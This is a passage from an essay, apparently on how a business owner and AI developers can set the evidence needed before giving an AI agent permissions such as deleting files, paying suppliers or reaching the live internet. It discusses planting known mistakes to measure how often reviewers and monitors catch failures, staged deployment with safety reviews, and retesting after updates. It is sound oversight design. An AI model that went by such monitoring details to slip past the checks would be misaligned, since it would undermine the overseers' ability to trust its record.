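Eighteen well-filed invoices would justify the first permission, but they would be very little evidence of how the system would handle payments. At 15 deletions a day, the last permission would take almost four years to earn, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Buying a backup reduces the requirement to 93 deletions, which would take about six working days. When a failure would do serious damage, it is usually quicker to limit the damage than to wait for a record long enough to rule out the failure.

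These figures hold only if the owner would notice every failure. She can test this by adding known mistakes to the work she reviews. If she catches half of them, she needs twice as many clean runs. The runs should also include month-ends and unusual suppliers, because 93 payments to the same landlord are closer to one observation than to 93.

Access to the live internet is different, because one failure can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and the developer can't measure that harm in minutes. A record from a closed environment could not justify such access on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving a model gradually from sealed research environments to use by staff and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. At each review, the company could publish which version it had tested, on what work, the number of independent runs, and the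 share of planted failures its monitors had caught, so that outsiders could calculate the bound themselves.

After an update, the owner can have the new version redo her last 93 payments, including the awkward ones, on a copy of the accounts. If it gets them all right, she has reasonable grounds for letting it go on paying suppliers that same day. A new bookkeeper would need weeks to give her the same evidence.
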